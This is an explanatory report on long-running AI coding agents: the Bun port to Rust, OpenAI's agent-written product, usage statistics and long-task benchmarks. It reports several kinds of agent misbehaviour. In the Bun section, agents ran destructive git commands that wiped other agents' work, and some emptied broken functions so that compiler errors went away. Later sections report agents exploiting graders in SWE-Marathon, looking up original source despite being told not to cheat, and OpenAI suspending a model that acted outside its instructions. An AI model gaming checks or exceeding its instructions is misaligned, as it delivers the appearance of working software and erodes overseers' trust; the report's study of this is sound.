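The full translation went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one folder, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, including the other agents' work. Another agent brought the changes back, and a third ran a command that discards them. Sumner could not give every agent its own copy of Bun's large repository because the disk would have filled up. He had Claude rewrite the workflow to ban such commands, then split the work among 64 agents, with 16 in each of four copies.

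The agents then committed about 758,000 lines of draft code between seven in the morning and four in the afternoon of 4 May, by the sum of the hourly totals in Sumner's chart of the run. That was three quarters of the roughly one million lines that the finished port added. None of this code worked yet, because the agents had translated the files without compiling them.

The table shows the stages that followed. The durations are mostly rough ones from The Pragmatic Engineer.

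| Stage | Time taken | Check on the agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Translate 1,448 files | about two days | two reviewing agents, comparing with the Zig |
| Fix about 16,000 compiler errors | about 12 hours | Rust compiler and reviewers |
| Get simple commands, then tests, running on one machine | about two days | crash reports, failed tests and reviewers |
| Pass the whole test suite on six platforms | two to three days | test servers |
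| Clean up and merge | the rest | the same test suite |

The agents used the Rust compiler's errors as their list of work. Sumner had split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, called crates, so the workflow could compile a crate, sort its errors by file and hand them out to agents. But when he asked the agents to get all the crates to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the features along with the errors. Others wrote long comments to justify odd workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

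Once everything compiled, the agents got Bun to print its version number, then got it to run a test file, and then worked through the test suite. Some tests use up every network connection on the machine or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the tests' memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### How a test suite can judge a program in either language

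Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs. A test might have Bun read a configuration file, then compare the result with the expected one. The test doesn't depend on whether the code that reads the file is in Zig or Rust, so the existing suite could check the Rust version unchanged. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, calls this a crucial factor in the port, because the tests could serve as a definition of correct behaviour. If Bun's developers had written the tests in Zig against its internal functions, the agents would have had to translate those too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden a mistake in the program.

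The suite was also unusually large, with 60,624 tests on Linux that make almost 1.4 million checks. In the first run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later, only 23 failed. Windows was the last platform to pass in full, on 11 May.

Some tests expected a limitation of the old program. One gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack memory. The Rust version used less stack memory and read the file, so the test failed. Sumner does not say whether the agents changed the test or the program. He reports that they skipped or deleted no tests, but that count does not include tests they edited.

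The software developer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that people undersell the port when they call it easy because the agents had an oracle to check their work against. He thinks anyone who builds a way to verify the work and directs the AI properly can get highly complex software from it. But Sumner did not have to build most of that verification for the port, because Bun already had a test suite. The Pragmatic Engineer lists an extremely robust test suite among its conditions for repeating the port, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens.

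### Six days, ten days or eleven

Reports give several durations for the move. devtake, a technology site, repeated the claim that the agents wrote 960,000 lines in six days. Six days is the time from the start on 3 May to 9 May, when users of the forum Hacker News discussed the first widely shared result in the thread *Bun's experimental Rust rewrite hits 99.8% test compatibility on Linux x64 glibc*. That result applied to one kind of Linux. The 0.2% of tests that still failed came to about 120 out of some 60,000, and the agents had not yet finished the other platforms.

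The eleven days run from 3 May to 14 May, when a merge replaced the Zig code in Bun's main repository with Rust. The first commit came on the morning of 4 May, slightly less than ten days before the merge.

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* combined the two milestones, reporting 99.8% of tests passing alongside eleven days to merge. Sumner says every test passed on all six platforms before he merged. The announcement also mentions "hundreds of agents working in parallel", while Sumner says about 64 ran at the peak. Anthropic may have been counting agents that worked one after another.

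Reports of the port's size also differ. Anthropic gives roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, while Sumner says the merge added 1,009,272 lines. Some counts probably leave out comments, as Sumner's figure for the Zig code does.

### What Sumner did during the run

Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the eleven days. He read their output by hand and had Claude edit the workflow when he found a problem. His rule was to fix the process that produced the bad code, not the code itself. His interventions included the ban on certain Git commands, the split into four copies of the repository, the stricter reviewers and the limits on the tests. At other times the agents worked without him. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m., partly while Sumner slept.

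*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, tries to separate Sumner's work from the agents' by time zone. It attributes the 6,667 commits from machines set to universal time to agents, and the 88 in Pacific time, about 1.3% of the total, to Sumner personally. That percentage is a poor measure of his share. Agents running on a laptop in California would also commit in Pacific time, and when Sumner changed the instructions for 64 agents with one sentence, he made no commit of his own.

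Sumner says he read a lot of the new code side by side with the old and checked that the reviewing agents caught real differences. He cannot have read all of it before the merge, because a million lines at one line per second would take more than eleven days without a break. People therefore steered the port closely but did not review most of the code, which makes it hard to compare with the other projects' claims of autonomy.

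Early in the port, on 5 May, Sumner told Hacker News readers that there was a very high chance he would throw out all the code. Posting there as Jarred, he later explained that the compiler was reporting over 16,000 errors at the time and that he had not expected the port to work so quickly.

### Tokens, money and human time

Before the merge, the agents produced 690 million output tokens and read 5.9 billion tokens of new input. They also reread 72 billion tokens cached from earlier requests, which are much cheaper than new input. Sumner estimates the total cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That is about 16 cents per added line, compared with about 20 cents for Carlini's compiler. Anthropic's own cost was presumably lower.

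Sumner writes that the workflows kept 64 agents running for eleven days, which would be 16,896 agent-hours if they all worked the whole time. But his chart suggests that they were not always busy. They made 695 commits in the peak hour and no more than six in any hour on 10 May.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year, or around 6,000 working hours at METR's 167 hours per month. Nobody has timed people doing the port, and Sumner ran it himself, so his estimate deserves caution. Most of the work was also translating separate files and fixing separate errors, so 6,000 hours is the total labour, which METR would not count as the task length. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, called $165,000 an "incredible deal" in comments reproduced by The Pragmatic Engineer. He added that Fable works best on hard, focused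 tasks with a clear signal of success.

### After the merge

On 14 May, Sumner was confident enough to merge the Rust version, but not to release it. Its first stable release, Bun 1.4, came 14 weeks later, on 20 August, so the eleven days were only about a tenth of the time from the start of the port to its stable release. Between the merge and the release, the Bun team ran eleven rounds of automated security review and addressed the findings. It also began continuously fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means feeding them generated input to make them fail. The fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes, written by Claude and reviewed by people.

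By early July the team knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, code inside a Zig assertion, which checks that a condition holds, still runs in release builds, but those builds omit the Rust version that the agents chose. One such assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needed for reloading web pages during development, so reloading broke for some users even though it worked in the developers' test builds.

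Another fault arose because an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder where the Zig code used a much larger number. Its comment said that a later stage should supply the real value, but none did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The reviewers let the placeholder through even though they had the Zig code to compare with.

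Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the new version had fixed. When he built the same small project 2,000 times within one process, the old version's memory use climbed to 6,745 megabytes, while the new version's levelled off at about 609. Some of these gains came from work done after the translation, such as better tools for finding leaks.

Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked this on his own computer in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. Prisma, a database company, tested a preview of the Rust version against a memory leak and a fault that left queries waiting forever after a server resumed from a pause. Sumner quotes Prisma engineer Alexey Orlenko as saying that the new version handled both perfectly.

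In its release announcement, Bun (2026) claims to have fixed more than 2,900 issues, cut memory use by up to 35% and made starts much faster. But the announcement covers all changes since Bun 1.3.0, and Bun attributes many of the improvements to changes in how it handles memory, which had nothing to do with the choice of language.

### Andrew Kelley's objections

The most prominent critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. He has an interest too, since Bun was one of Zig's best-known users and gave Zig's foundation $60,000 a year, donations that stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) does not dispute that the port succeeded, and he admits he had not thought the technology was ready for it. Sumner does not appear to have answered Kelley's post directly, so Sumner's side of the argument comes from his own post and earlier comments.

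Sumner relied on the test suite to catch faults in a million lines of what Kelley calls "unreviewed slop". Kelley's strongest objection is that the Zig version had passed the same suite and still had all the bugs that Sumner complained about. The objection is sound but limited. The old bugs survived in places that the tests did not reach, and new ones could too, as the 19 known faults did.

Sumner also had agents compare every file with its original, and the Rust compiler ruled out many memory errors. But Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to do things that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks in July, partly because Bun depends on libraries written in C and C++. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the procedure as real engineering, citing the written guide, the trial run and the corrections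 to the process. These are good reasons to trust the method, but they don't show how many faults remain.

Kelley has a stronger case on speed and size. Sumner measured a 2% to 5% speed gain and connected it to link-time optimisation, which improves a program across its separately compiled parts. Kelley replies that Zig had offered this for as long as Bun had existed. He also argues that the work to shrink the program had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's own figures support much of this. The translation saved 6.8 megabytes on Linux, and later changes brought the total saving to 18 megabytes by July. Sumner attributes even the first 6.8 megabytes largely to Bun's overuse of a Zig feature that runs code during compilation. Kelley says his team had warned about this overuse for years.

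Sumner wrote that the team fuzzed Bun around the clock before the port, but Kelley says the team told him on calls that it was not fuzzing anything. Readers on Hacker News suggested that both could be right if the fuzzing had started only recently. Neither man has published anything that would settle the question.

Kelley also asked how long the Rust version takes to compile. He can build the Zig compiler, which is about as large as Bun was, in 16 seconds from scratch and in 90 milliseconds after a small edit. Sumner had said in May that the Rust version's compile time was "basically the same" as with Bun's own modified Zig compiler, but he gave no timings. Commenters objected that the comparison used an older version of Zig without the newest improvements. Compile time also matters for agents, which wait for the compiler whenever they check a change.

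Kelley and Sumner disagree about what removes bugs. Kelley thinks a team removes them by spending time on them, and gives the example of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig. Sumner thinks Bun's bugs came largely from mixing automatic and manual memory management, which few other Zig programs do, and that a compiler enforces rules better than a style guide. The port doesn't show who is right, because the Bun team changed the language and greatly increased its testing, fuzzing and security review at about the same time.

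## How much of the work did people do?

Sumner steered the Bun port almost the whole time, while nobody could message the browser's agents after a run started. But people still contributed to the browser, mostly in ways that a count of messages would miss.

People can contribute to a project in eight ways. Before the agents start, people choose the task, write the specification, build or pick a verifier, and sometimes divide the work into parts. While the agents work, people can intervene by sending a message or changing the tests, tools and instructions the agents use. They can also restart a stalled run or discard one that has gone wrong. Afterwards they review the result and repair the faults they or their users find.

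The table compares four of the reported projects on these points. For the chat application, "not disclosed" means neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor press reports of the launch gave the information.

| Point | C compiler | Browser | Bun port | Sonnet 4.5 chat application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Carlini, as a test of the model's limits | Lin, as a test of the harness | Sumner, as a week's trial | Anthropic, as a test of the model |
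| Writing the specification | goals and some design decisions; prompt not disclosed | instructions revised between runs, not disclosed; official web standards | the existing Zig program, plus a guide that Claude wrote with Sumner | not disclosed |
| Building the verifier | existing test suites, new tests and the GCC harness | Rust compiler and reference screenshots | Bun's existing test suite and the Rust compiler | not disclosed |
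| Dividing the work | agents chose tasks; Carlini assigned special roles and found a way to split the kernel | people set the main streams; planner agents did the rest | by file, compiler error and failing test, in workflows that Claude wrote | not disclosed |
| Intervening during the run | new tests and stricter checks; no interactive debugging | none possible except stopping the run | frequent changes to the workflows | "by itself" or with "minimal oversight", depending on the report |
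| Restarting or discarding runs | automatic restarts; discarded runs not disclosed | several earlier runs and harness designs | three-file trial; full translation halted and resumed | not disclosed |
| Reviewing the result | Carlini judged the code reasonable; nobody validated all of it | Lin assessed each run; code review not disclosed | Sumner read part of the code and checked the reviewing agents | not disclosed |
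| Repairing it afterwards | agents kept working on the code | build errors fixed within days, by whom not disclosed | 19 known faults fixed; 14 weeks of further work before the stable release | not disclosed |

Of the three documented projects, Lin's involved human work mostly between runs, Sumner's during the run, and Carlini's on the tests. None of these developers published the total hours people worked, which would be the simplest measure to compare.

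Preparation is also hard to separate from intervention. Carlini describes a method in which agents work "without active human intervention", but he kept adding tests as they worked, and a new test can redirect sixteen agents as effectively as a message. Stopping the agents is an intervention too. In 2026 OpenAI suspended internal use of a long-running model after it acted outside its instructions, then resumed use with monitoring.

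Review is the weakest part of these reports. Sumner reviewed more than the others, and before merging he also checked by hand that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands himself. Carlini, who used to look for security holes for a living, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He calls the prospect of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified "a real concern".

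### Writing no code and not intervening

Developers make two similar-sounding claims about long runs, and either can be true without the other. "No human wrote code" means that agents typed the program, while "no human intervened" means that people left the agents alone for a period of time.

The agents that built the browser worked for about a week without instructions from a person, but the finished program relied on libraries that people had written. In OpenAI's 25-hour run, the agent appears to have written all the new code without further instructions, although an employee had supplied the goal and the ground rules in advance. A team can also write no code and still direct an agent every few minutes.

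People often direct the work closely even when the agent writes nearly all the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from public repositories whose developers had agreed to record them. In 41% of these sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that ended up in the project. The most common type of user in those sessions, as classified by a language model, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Users also put more effort into prompting when the agent wrote nearly all the code than when they shared the coding.

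### Five months of steering at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a much larger project of this kind at OpenAI. In late August 2025, three engineers began building a software product under the rule that Codex would write every line, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines of code and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. He says that people directed the work and agents carried it out.

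About 1,500 of the agents' pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, were accepted in that time. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, which implies about 430 days of human work. The team, which has since grown to seven, estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but Lopopolo does not explain the estimate.

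Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on the environment the engineers had given the agent, not on the agent's ability. The engineers broke large goals into small pieces and had Codex build each one. When it failed, they asked what tool or information it lacked, then had Codex add that to the repository. They also set priorities, turned users' comments into acceptance criteria, and validated the results.

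As Codex produced more code, the people checking it could not keep up, so the engineers made the product easier for the agent to inspect. Codex could start a separate copy of the application for every change, operate it through a browser, and search its logs and performance measurements. It could then test for itself whether the application met an instruction such as "the program must start in under 800 milliseconds".

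The engineers also imposed a strict structure on the code, dividing each part of the product into fixed layers and allowing dependencies between layers in only one direction. Automatic checks enforced these rules, and their error messages included instructions for the agent on how to fix the violation. Lopopolo writes that teams usually put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the start.

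Even so, the code deteriorated. Codex copied patterns that were already in the repository, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". When the cleanup could not keep pace, the engineers wrote their preferences down as rules and set up regular Codex jobs to look for violations and propose fixes. A person could review most of these fixes in under a minute.

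By February 2026, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, fix it, test the fix in the running application, respond to reviews and merge the change, all from a single prompt. It asked a person only when a decision needed judgement, and people no longer had to review every change. These fixes needed almost no human involvement because the engineers had already put their work into the repository. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the same would happen elsewhere without similar investment. He also does not know whether the design of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

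The project lasted five months, but the only duration Lopopolo gives for a single task is more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. He does not name the product, so outsiders cannot judge the code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the project on software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

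### How long agents work in ordinary use

Long runs are rare in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working on a user's message and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable.

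Only the longest turns changed much in length. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. A thirty-hour run is 2,400 times as long as the median turn and about 40 times as long as a turn at the 99.9th percentile.

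Baumann and colleagues found a similar extreme in independent data updated in September 2026, with the 99.9th-percentile turn lasting almost an hour. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. About 59% of the code agents wrote remained in the versions users saved. These users are early adopters working on public projects, and most of the data comes from Claude Code, so the figures may not apply to company programmers or other agents.

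A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command, though some led to more than a hundred. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

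The agent also did more per prompt for people who knew their subject, with about 12 actions in sessions the classifier rated as expert, compared with five for novices. Much of an agent's apparent independence therefore depends on who wrote the prompt, at least in ordinary sessions.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which add up all the time Codex worked for each person in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Employees outside the top 1% did not run agents continuously, although OpenAI does not limit their use and they know the product unusually well.

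People outside OpenAI used Codex much less. About two thirds of them never had two agents working at once during the week the researchers examined, compared with about a tenth of OpenAI's employees.

The size of people's requests has grown much faster. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of the sampled individual users made at least one request that month estimated at eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes these estimates as directional, not exact. They also measure what users requested, not what Codex completed. The largest requests tend to come at the start of a conversation, followed by smaller corrections and additions.

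All the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI leave out non-interactive use, in which a script starts the agent and no person is present. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. The figures therefore describe how people work with an agent when they are there to answer it, and can't be used to estimate how common unattended runs like Carlini's restart loop have become.

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is reasonable evidence that the models have unused capacity, but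 it does not show how much. Many turns are short because the user wanted something small, so the median turn length of 45 seconds does not show that agents fail after 45 seconds.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They appear to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

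Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. But Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The two studies cover different users and agents, and Anthropic measured its own product. A question in the middle of a task is useful to someone at the keyboard, but it would halt an overnight run.

### Do managers not do the same?

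Managers also choose projects, write requirements, divide the work and check the result, but people don't say that managers wrote the software. On this view, critics overstate the human share in the long runs by counting work that managers also do for human teams. Lopopolo likens his team's work to leading a large engineering organisation that enforces a few boundaries and leaves the rest to its teams.

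The objection applies to much of the table. METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools, which suggests a way to decide how much. If skilled people would have needed the same help, that help should not count against the agent. A human team porting Bun would have used the existing test suite and the Zig code, and a human team writing a compiler would have used published test suites. Both teams would have needed someone to tell them what to build.

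People also did work that the manager of a competent engineering team would not normally have to do. Competent engineers don't need a rule against running commands that erase their colleagues' unfinished work, or against emptying a broken function to make an error disappear, but Sumner had to have both rules added. Carlini had to divide the work on the kernel among his agents, which a senior engineer on a human team would probably have done without the manager. In both projects, a person did part of the engineering but wrote none of the finished program.

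People also remember corrections longer. An engineer who learns in a meeting how the team wants errors handled will usually remember it the next week. Lopopolo's team had to put such agreements into the repository, because a decision that existed only in a chat thread was as unknown to Codex as to someone hired three months later. Managers also have to tell new employees about such agreements, but they don't have to repeat them every session.

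The comparison to a manager fits the showcases better than it fits ordinary use. Lin and Carlini left their agents alone for long stretches, but a typical Claude Code user is back in the conversation within a minute, more like someone working at the same desk.

Managing people and directing agents may draw on similar skills. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. A session counted as a verified success if it achieved its goal and left hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic suggests that management skills may carry over, but also that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for.

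## What happens when independent testers set the task?

The companies behind the long runs chose their own projects, and in the best-documented cases people improved the set-up along the way. In a controlled test, the testers choose the tasks, limit what each agent may spend, let it try several times and publish failures as well as successes. They also hide some of the tests, because an agent that could see them all could write a program that passes just by looking up the expected answers.

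METR's time horizon comes from tests like these, though most of its tasks take a person less than a day. In 2026 several groups built tests of much longer work. In many, agents rebuild an existing program, because testers can then grade the result automatically by giving both programs the same input and comparing the output. Most real projects don't start with a finished copy of the product, which limits what such tests can show.

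### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR announced MirrorCode in April 2026, and Epoch AI presented an expanded version in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The test has 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression programs. For each one, the agent must write its own version that prints exactly the same output as the original. It gets the program's documentation, some example tests and the program itself, which it can run but not read. It has no internet access.

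The agent can run its code against the visible tests at any time. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, and a rebuild counts as solved only if it passes every test, including the hidden ones. Epoch AI grades rebuilds in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so a rebuild cannot pass by secretly calling it. Epoch AI also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current set-up. The harness is simple. It runs one agent in a loop and compacts the agent's context when the window fills.

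The best-known result is for gotree, a program for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's main *MirrorCode* page, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Nobody has checked this wide range by timing people.

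Epoch AI says the model "solved" gotree, but according to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The failed test covered an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Gotree is therefore unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although a user would probably never notice the difference. A human engineer might well have missed the same case.

At release, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Models that failed to rebuild a program completely still typically passed at least 90% of the program's tests. Epoch AI has since moved its leaderboard to a harder version without the small programs, so its current scores are not comparable with these.

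*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' results by program. Its writer, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, whose model came first. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

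"At least one perfect run" is a generous measure, because the researchers had agents rebuild many of the programs in six programming languages. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten and gets three attempts in each language would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one perfect run. The 56% solve rate is therefore a better guide to reliability than the count of 17 programs, which shows what agents can do on a good attempt.

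The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but Clark quotes the researchers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Either pkl is not among the largest programs, or the researchers are counting a near-perfect rebuild as a success, as they did with gotree.

Epoch AI also reports that an agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. That is longer than the runs that produced the C compiler, the browser or the Rust version of Bun. Epoch AI's page does not give the outcome. If The Decoder is right about the largest programs, the run did not produce a perfect rebuild, which would make it a rare published example of a very long run that missed its goal.

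The original program made the work easier to check. Epoch AI calls the program, its documentation and the example tests together "a precise specification", and an agent unsure how gotree handles an odd file can run gotree on one and see. Carlini needed GCC for the same purpose when his agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Clark sees this more as a skill than a crutch, since the agents worked out how an unfamiliar program behaves purely by experimenting with it. The agents still had to design the whole program themselves, unlike those that translated Bun file by file. But nobody had to decide what gotree should do, which is a large part of the work on a new product.

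### ProgramBench and the missing tests

ProgramBench is similar to MirrorCode, but agents did far worse on it. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), a group from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, had agents rebuild 200 programs ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. Each agent could run the original and read its documentation, and had up to six hours and 1,000 steps. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

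Passing every test is a strict standard when the median program has 770 of them. If a rebuild had a 99.9% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 770 less than half the time. At 99% per test, the chance is about one in 2,300. The researchers also report the share of tests passed, but warn that one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw and that this share is not a reliable measure of how much of the program works.

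Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench. The benchmarks use different programs, which probably explains part of the gap. MirrorCode's agents could also see about two thirds of the tests, while ProgramBench's agents saw none and had to devise every check themselves. ProgramBench's agents also stopped early. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls per program, far below the limit of 1,000 steps, and spent $3.81, compared with $251 on gotree. Without a list of failing tests, agents apparently had little reason to continue.

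Results had barely improved by October. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models in ProgramBench's standard harness still fully rebuilt none of the programs, and that the best other systems fully rebuilt about 0.5%, or one in 200. The comparison includes Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both had successors by then.

They also tested their own harness on a small model, Qwen3.8-27B. One agent studies the original program and writes down its behaviour, another writes the new version from those notes, and the first then compares the two programs and lists the differences for the next round. This raised the share of tests passed from 35% to 56%, mostly in the first three rounds, but the share of programs fully rebuilt stayed at about 0.5%.

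### Memorised code

The programs in these tests are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that seems to work out a program's behaviour may be drawing partly on that data. Lattner pointed out that the agents that wrote the C compiler had the same advantage.

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not dominate the results but may contribute to them. The tests are reasonable evidence that a model can succeed without reciting code and that being able to recite it does not guarantee success. They are weaker evidence against subtler help from memory, since a model may remember a program's structure, or which unusual cases the program has to handle, without being able to reproduce any of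 its code.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried to stop agents from reciting memorized code by making them write in a different programming language from the original. If memory were the main source of success, every model's score should have dropped. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models may be poor at choosing a language that suits them, so a forced switch can help by accident. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of the language.

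The researchers also gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the researchers decided that testers should block internet access.

In their November 2026 test, *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin altered some of the published test cases so that an agent could not have memorised the answers. For PHP and Ruby interpreters, they also compared the structure of the agents' code with the original to catch copies in which only the names had changed. They say they still cannot rule out memorisation.

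### FrontierSWE and Harness-of-Harness

FrontierSWE gives agents up to 20 hours of clock time per task, which is not a measure of the task's length. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September version has 34 tasks, including rewriting Git in Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times, and the main score is the average.

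FrontierSWE awards partial credit from 0 to 100%, so an average of 70% could mean that an agent finished most tasks or got most of the way through all of them. Other tests are stricter. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 long tasks, on which agents used an average of 27 million tokens, about twice as many as OpenAI's 25-hour Codex run used. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of the runs, agents tried to exploit the test environment or the grading program to avoid doing the work.

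A better harness can raise scores on such tests considerably. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wraps existing coding agents in a repeating loop of planning, coding and testing. A planner, which cannot change the code, reads the requirements and the latest test report and chooses one small, complete step. The step must add a new feature as well as repair known faults, so that the agents do not spend every round on minor fixes, as Cursor's early agents tended to. A developer writes the code, and a separate tester checks the result and reports to the planner for the next round.

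The researchers tested three combinations of agent and model on FrontierSWE, ProgramBench and a game-making test. After three rounds, the agents scored on average 52% higher than the same agents without the loop. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40 to 60 points would count as 50%. The absolute gains were 19 to 29 points on FrontierSWE and 6 to 17 on ProgramBench. On FrontierSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 22% to about 73% after ten rounds, though each extra round uses more computing.

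Yan and colleagues also used the loop to build a first-person shooter from a high-level description, over several days and more than 70 rounds. They report a playable game with a coherent story, working combat, and polished graphics and sound. The agents had tools for working with a game engine and for finding or generating artwork, which they did not have in the tests. Like the companies' showcases, the game is a single project that its developers chose and describe themselves. But the game, its code and the record of its development are public, so outsiders can at least play it and see how it was made.

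### Building on their own code

Real software has to keep changing, whereas rebuilding a program ends with one finished version. *Multi-step SWE*, by Zeng and colleagues at the company Klavis AI, tests how agents handle continued change. Its 69 tasks each have 5 to 15 steps, and the agent starts each new step from the code it left at the end of the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it release by release to version 5.5. The time limit is two to four hours per step and 10 to 60 hours per task.

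The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step in 18.5% of its attempts and solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps. If steps passed or failed independently at that rate, it would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time, so its successes and failures must cluster.

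Across all nine models, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success but only 14% of those that followed a failure. Earlier mistakes left in the code may explain the gap, or some tasks may be harder from start to finish. The researchers plan to separate these explanations by letting agents start each step from a correct solution.

*Multi-step SWE* scores only whether the code works. The SlopCodeBench test also scores code quality as a project grows. Agents build Python programs and extend them in stages, with 196 checkpoints in all. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) argues that pass rates miss defects the tests don't check for, and that code from language models tends to be repetitive and needlessly complicated. Its measures include verbosity and erosion, which captures how bloated the code has become.

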